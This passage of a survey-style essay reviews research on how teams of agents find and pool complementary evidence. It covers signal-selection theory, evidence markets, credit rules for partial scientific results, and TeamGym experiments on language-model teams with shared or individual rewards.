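A coordinating agent can avoid the short-sightedness of individual researchers by choosing a whole set of experiments and assigning them, but it has to find a good set. Chen and Waggoner study this problem for a decision maker who has a limited budget and can ask what any set of signals would be worth.

If the signals are weak substitutes, efficient methods guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable value. When all signals cost the same, repeatedly adding the signal that helps most is enough. Suppose the coordinator can afford k signals. At any stage, adding the best set of k signals would close the whole gap between the current value and the best value. Because the signals are substitutes, their separate contributions add up to at least their joint contribution, so the most helpful signal closes at least 1/k of the gap. After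 k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is less than 1/e.

This argument fails for complements, because each signal in the best set may add nothing on its own. With a budget of two experiments, a coordinator that adds one at a time would run C twice and get 0.219 bits, whereas A and B would give it a full bit. If C were right only 51% of the time, the coordinator would still run C twice and get almost no information.

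More careful search doesn't solve the problem in general. Chen and Waggoner prove that with complements, no method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value unless the number of sets it queries grows exponentially with the number of signals. This is true even if the signals are independent fair bits.

For example, suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten particular bits equal 1, and the coordinator doesn't know which ten of 40 candidates matter. Any set missing one of the ten is worth nothing, and there are about 848 million sets of ten to try. The problem becomes easy if the coordinator can ask about larger sets, because it can start with all 40 and drop bits one at a time. The theorem implies that in other cases, even being able to ask about larger sets doesn't help.

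The result is less discouraging for a coordinator that knows something about the question. If it expects complements to come in small groups, it can check them all, since 40 candidate experiments form only 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A language model may also infer from the question that the order and the delivery record should be combined. Chen and Waggoner's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns coordinators that learn about signals only by querying the value of sets of them.

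When the coordinator finds two complementary experiments, it should consider giving both to one agent and paying for the joint result. Assigning them to separate agents who bear their own costs risks an equilibrium in which neither agent runs its experiment.

### Agents that can buy the missing evidence

An agent may also be able to pay for evidence that a teammate already has. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) adds this possibility to the prediction markets that Ostrovsky studied. Before each trade, a trader can buy a signal about the state of the world, and more informative signals cost more. A price can now stay stuck only if no trader would immediately gain from buying a signal. If some trader would gain wherever the price could otherwise get stuck, the price converges to the true value in every equilibrium.

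Buying evidence can solve the problem in the connector case. If one bit is worth $100 and the price is stuck at 50 cents, Alice gains by buying the delivery record for less than $100 and correcting the price herself. However, the team then pays for a record that Bob already had.

This fails for some starting beliefs. Suppose the connectors almost always match, and each of the two possible mismatches has a probability of 0.1%. Whatever Alice or Bob sees, the chance of a wrong delivery is 0.2%, so they agree on a price of 0.2 cents. Learning the truth would be worth only about $2 on average. If finding out costs $3, neither of them will pay for it, and the price stays at 0.2 cents even when the delivery is wrong. However cheap the evidence is, the same thing happens if mismatches are rare enough.

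Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that this weakness depends on what the security pays:

- If it pays a different amount in every state, the market finds the true value once evidence is cheap enough, whatever the traders know at the start. The security that pays 2x + y dollars is an example.
- If it pays the same amount in two states and more in two others, or less in two others, the price may get stuck however cheap the evidence is. The XOR security is of this kind.
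- If it pays one amount in a single state and another amount in all the rest, the market works even when traders can't buy evidence. The AND security is of this kind.

As evidence gets easier to gather, a market can go abruptly from unreliable to reliable, whereas the average of the traders' separate opinions improves gradually. A small reduction in the effort of searching could therefore make a large difference to a team that pools its evidence through a market. But the theory assumes that trading never ends and that the traders' initial information, when combined, already reveals the answer. It doesn't show that agents who start with no information would gather the evidence.

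### Credit for partial results

An agent that makes the first discovery in a longer project has to decide whether to share it. Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, illustrates the choice with the laser. In 1958, Schawlow and Townes figured out how a laser could work, and they published the idea and applied for a patent before building a laser. They got the patent, beating a rival named Gould who applied a few months later. But their paper set off a race among American laboratories, and in May 1960 another scientist, Maiman, built the first working laser.

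In Boyer's model, two scientists work through the same chain of steps. The first to publish a step earns the reward for it, but publishing lets the other scientist catch up. Boyer finds that in some simple situations even selfish scientists should publish each step immediately. When some steps are much harder or better rewarded than others, waiting can be better.

Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, calculate how large the early rewards have to be. In their first example, two equally able agents, Alice and Bob, work on a two-step project whose first step takes half as long as the second on average. Suppose Alice has just solved the first step. If she shares it, she collects its reward and has an even chance of winning the second. If she keeps it, she has a 1/3 chance of finishing the second step before Bob solves the first, in which case she collects both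 rewards. Otherwise, Bob collects the first reward and each has an even chance of winning the second.

The table shows what Alice can expect when the rewards total $100 and Bob shares his own results at once.

| First step pays | Second step pays | Alice shares | Alice waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $50 | $66.67 |
| $10 | $90 | $55 | $63.33 |
| $20 | $80 | $60 | $60 |
| $33.33 | $66.67 | $66.67 | $55.56 |

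When only the last step is rewarded, agents do better by waiting. Sequential scoring creates this incentive for an XOR pair because the agent that supplies the last piece gets the whole reward. An agent that finds the customer's order therefore has an incentive to withhold it and look for the delivery record too, rather than let a rival complete the answer.

The scheme in the last row rewards each step in proportion to the time it takes. Banerjee and colleagues prove that such rewards make immediate sharing an equilibrium for any project whose steps have no circular dependencies, provided that agents differ only in overall ability, not in which steps they are good at. If the steps form a single chain, the reward per hour of expected work can be lower for early steps, but it must be at least a fraction α of that for any later step, where α is the most able agent's share of the team's total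 ability. With ten equally able agents, α is 1/10.

This leaves room for the operator's estimates of difficulty to be off by up to a third in either direction when two equal agents work on a chain. With more than two agents, there may be other equilibria in which agents hold results back. The operator can rule these out by having some agents commit in advance to sharing their results, as long as those agents together are at least as able as any other single agent.

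Sharing results greatly speeds up a long project. Suppose the project has 20 steps that must be done in order, each of which takes one agent a day on average. Ten agents who share every result finish in two days on average. If they share nothing, the fastest takes about 14 days.

However, when several steps are open at once, the rewards that encourage sharing can also lead all the agents to work on the same step. This does no harm if the agents have the same strengths, but specialists lose much of their advantage. Banerjee and colleagues consider a project with as many independent steps as agents, where each agent is fast at a different step. By their formulas, ten agents who work on every step together take five days on average, while ten who each do the step they are fast at take less than three. With 100 agents, the averages are 50 days and about five.

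The connector case also has two independent steps, finding the order and finding the delivery record. A fixed reward for the first agent to share each fact would encourage agents to share it immediately. But the operator would have to list both facts in advance, as it would to credit them in an evidence market. The model also assumes agents are committed to the project and lose nothing by working on it, so it doesn't cover whether they would start.

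Heesen, in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, is more optimistic about sharing without special rewards. He argues from a game-theoretic model that scientists who only want credit will often follow the "communism" norm of sharing their results widely, even without a social contract or enforcement. But this relies on people giving credit for partial results. Boyer's model, for instance, covers only results substantial enough for a journal to accept. Half of an XOR pair might not qualify, because no reader could tell from it alone whether it mattered.

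### TeamGym and the reward for the final decision

TeamGym, an environment that Park and colleagues published in October 2026, tests teams of language models on evidence from real documents. Splitting the decisive facts lowered success by 22.9 points when teams received those facts directly. When agents had to find the facts in longer source material, success fell by a further 19.9 points. In one tax problem, an agent had to notice in a longer excerpt that a worker named George had received $5,012.

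No agent has enough evidence to solve these tasks alone but, unlike hidden profiles, the tasks aren't designed to mislead the agents. The experimenters decide which documents each agent gets, so the agents don't choose what to investigate, and TeamGym can't show whether a team would fall into a learning trap.

A coordinator can miss evidence by asking for too little. On financial problems, Park and colleagues compared a coordinator that questions one agent at a time with a fixed rotation in which every agent addresses the whole problem. The rotation did better by 17.8 percentage points when each agent had one decisive fact, and by 31.4 points when one agent had all but one of the decisive facts. The coordinator usually called on the relevant agents, but its narrow questions brought out only part of what the well-informed agent had. In a rerun with the same speakers, the coordinator's extra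 disadvantage when one agent had most of the facts was 15.5 points. It fell to 5.9 points when the coordinator's question included a list of the topics the agent had facts about and an instruction to cover each one.

An agent's contribution can also make the team's answer worse. On 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues gave some agents source material that contained no decisive facts. All the agents wrote their messages at the same time, so none could influence what the others wrote. The team was right 21.2% of the time when the final decision maker read every message, and 68.9% when it read only those from agents with decisive facts. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra messages were misleading or just made the discussion too long.

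A shared reward treats the agents who wrote the harmful messages the same as everyone else, while leave-one-out credit would give them −47.7 points as a group. The choice between the two rules should matter much less for the agents with decisive facts, because the team needs every one of those facts. Individual credit might therefore improve these teams mainly by teaching agents when to stay silent.

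Park and colleagues didn't test this. They trained small models with a single reward, GPT-5.5's score for the team's final decision. In one experiment, they trained a coordinator together with the agents it questioned. The average score on contract problems rose from 12.0% to 22.4%, and the share of problems in which the coordinator questioned every agent rose from 80.6% to 100%, although it wasn't directly rewarded for doing so. On merger agreements, which weren't in the training data, the coordinator again questioned every agent, but the average score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

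In another experiment without a coordinator, each agent either chose the next speaker or ended the discussion and made the decision. Training on financial problems raised the score of four-agent teams on 40 new problems from 25.5% to 40.8%, and the share of discussions in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%.

To find out what had improved, Park and colleagues paired discussions from before and after training with decision makers from before and after training. The table shows average scores on problems where both versions of the team completed their discussions.

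| Discussion | Untrained decision maker | Trained decision maker |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| After training | 56.6% | 56.8% |

The gain came almost entirely from better discussions, so a shared reward can teach agents to communicate better even when it depends only on the final decision. The experiments had no comparison group that received individual rewards, so they can't show whether leave-one-out credit or the Shapley value would have taught the agents more. SHARP rewards search agents individually, but its tests don't isolate complementary evidence.
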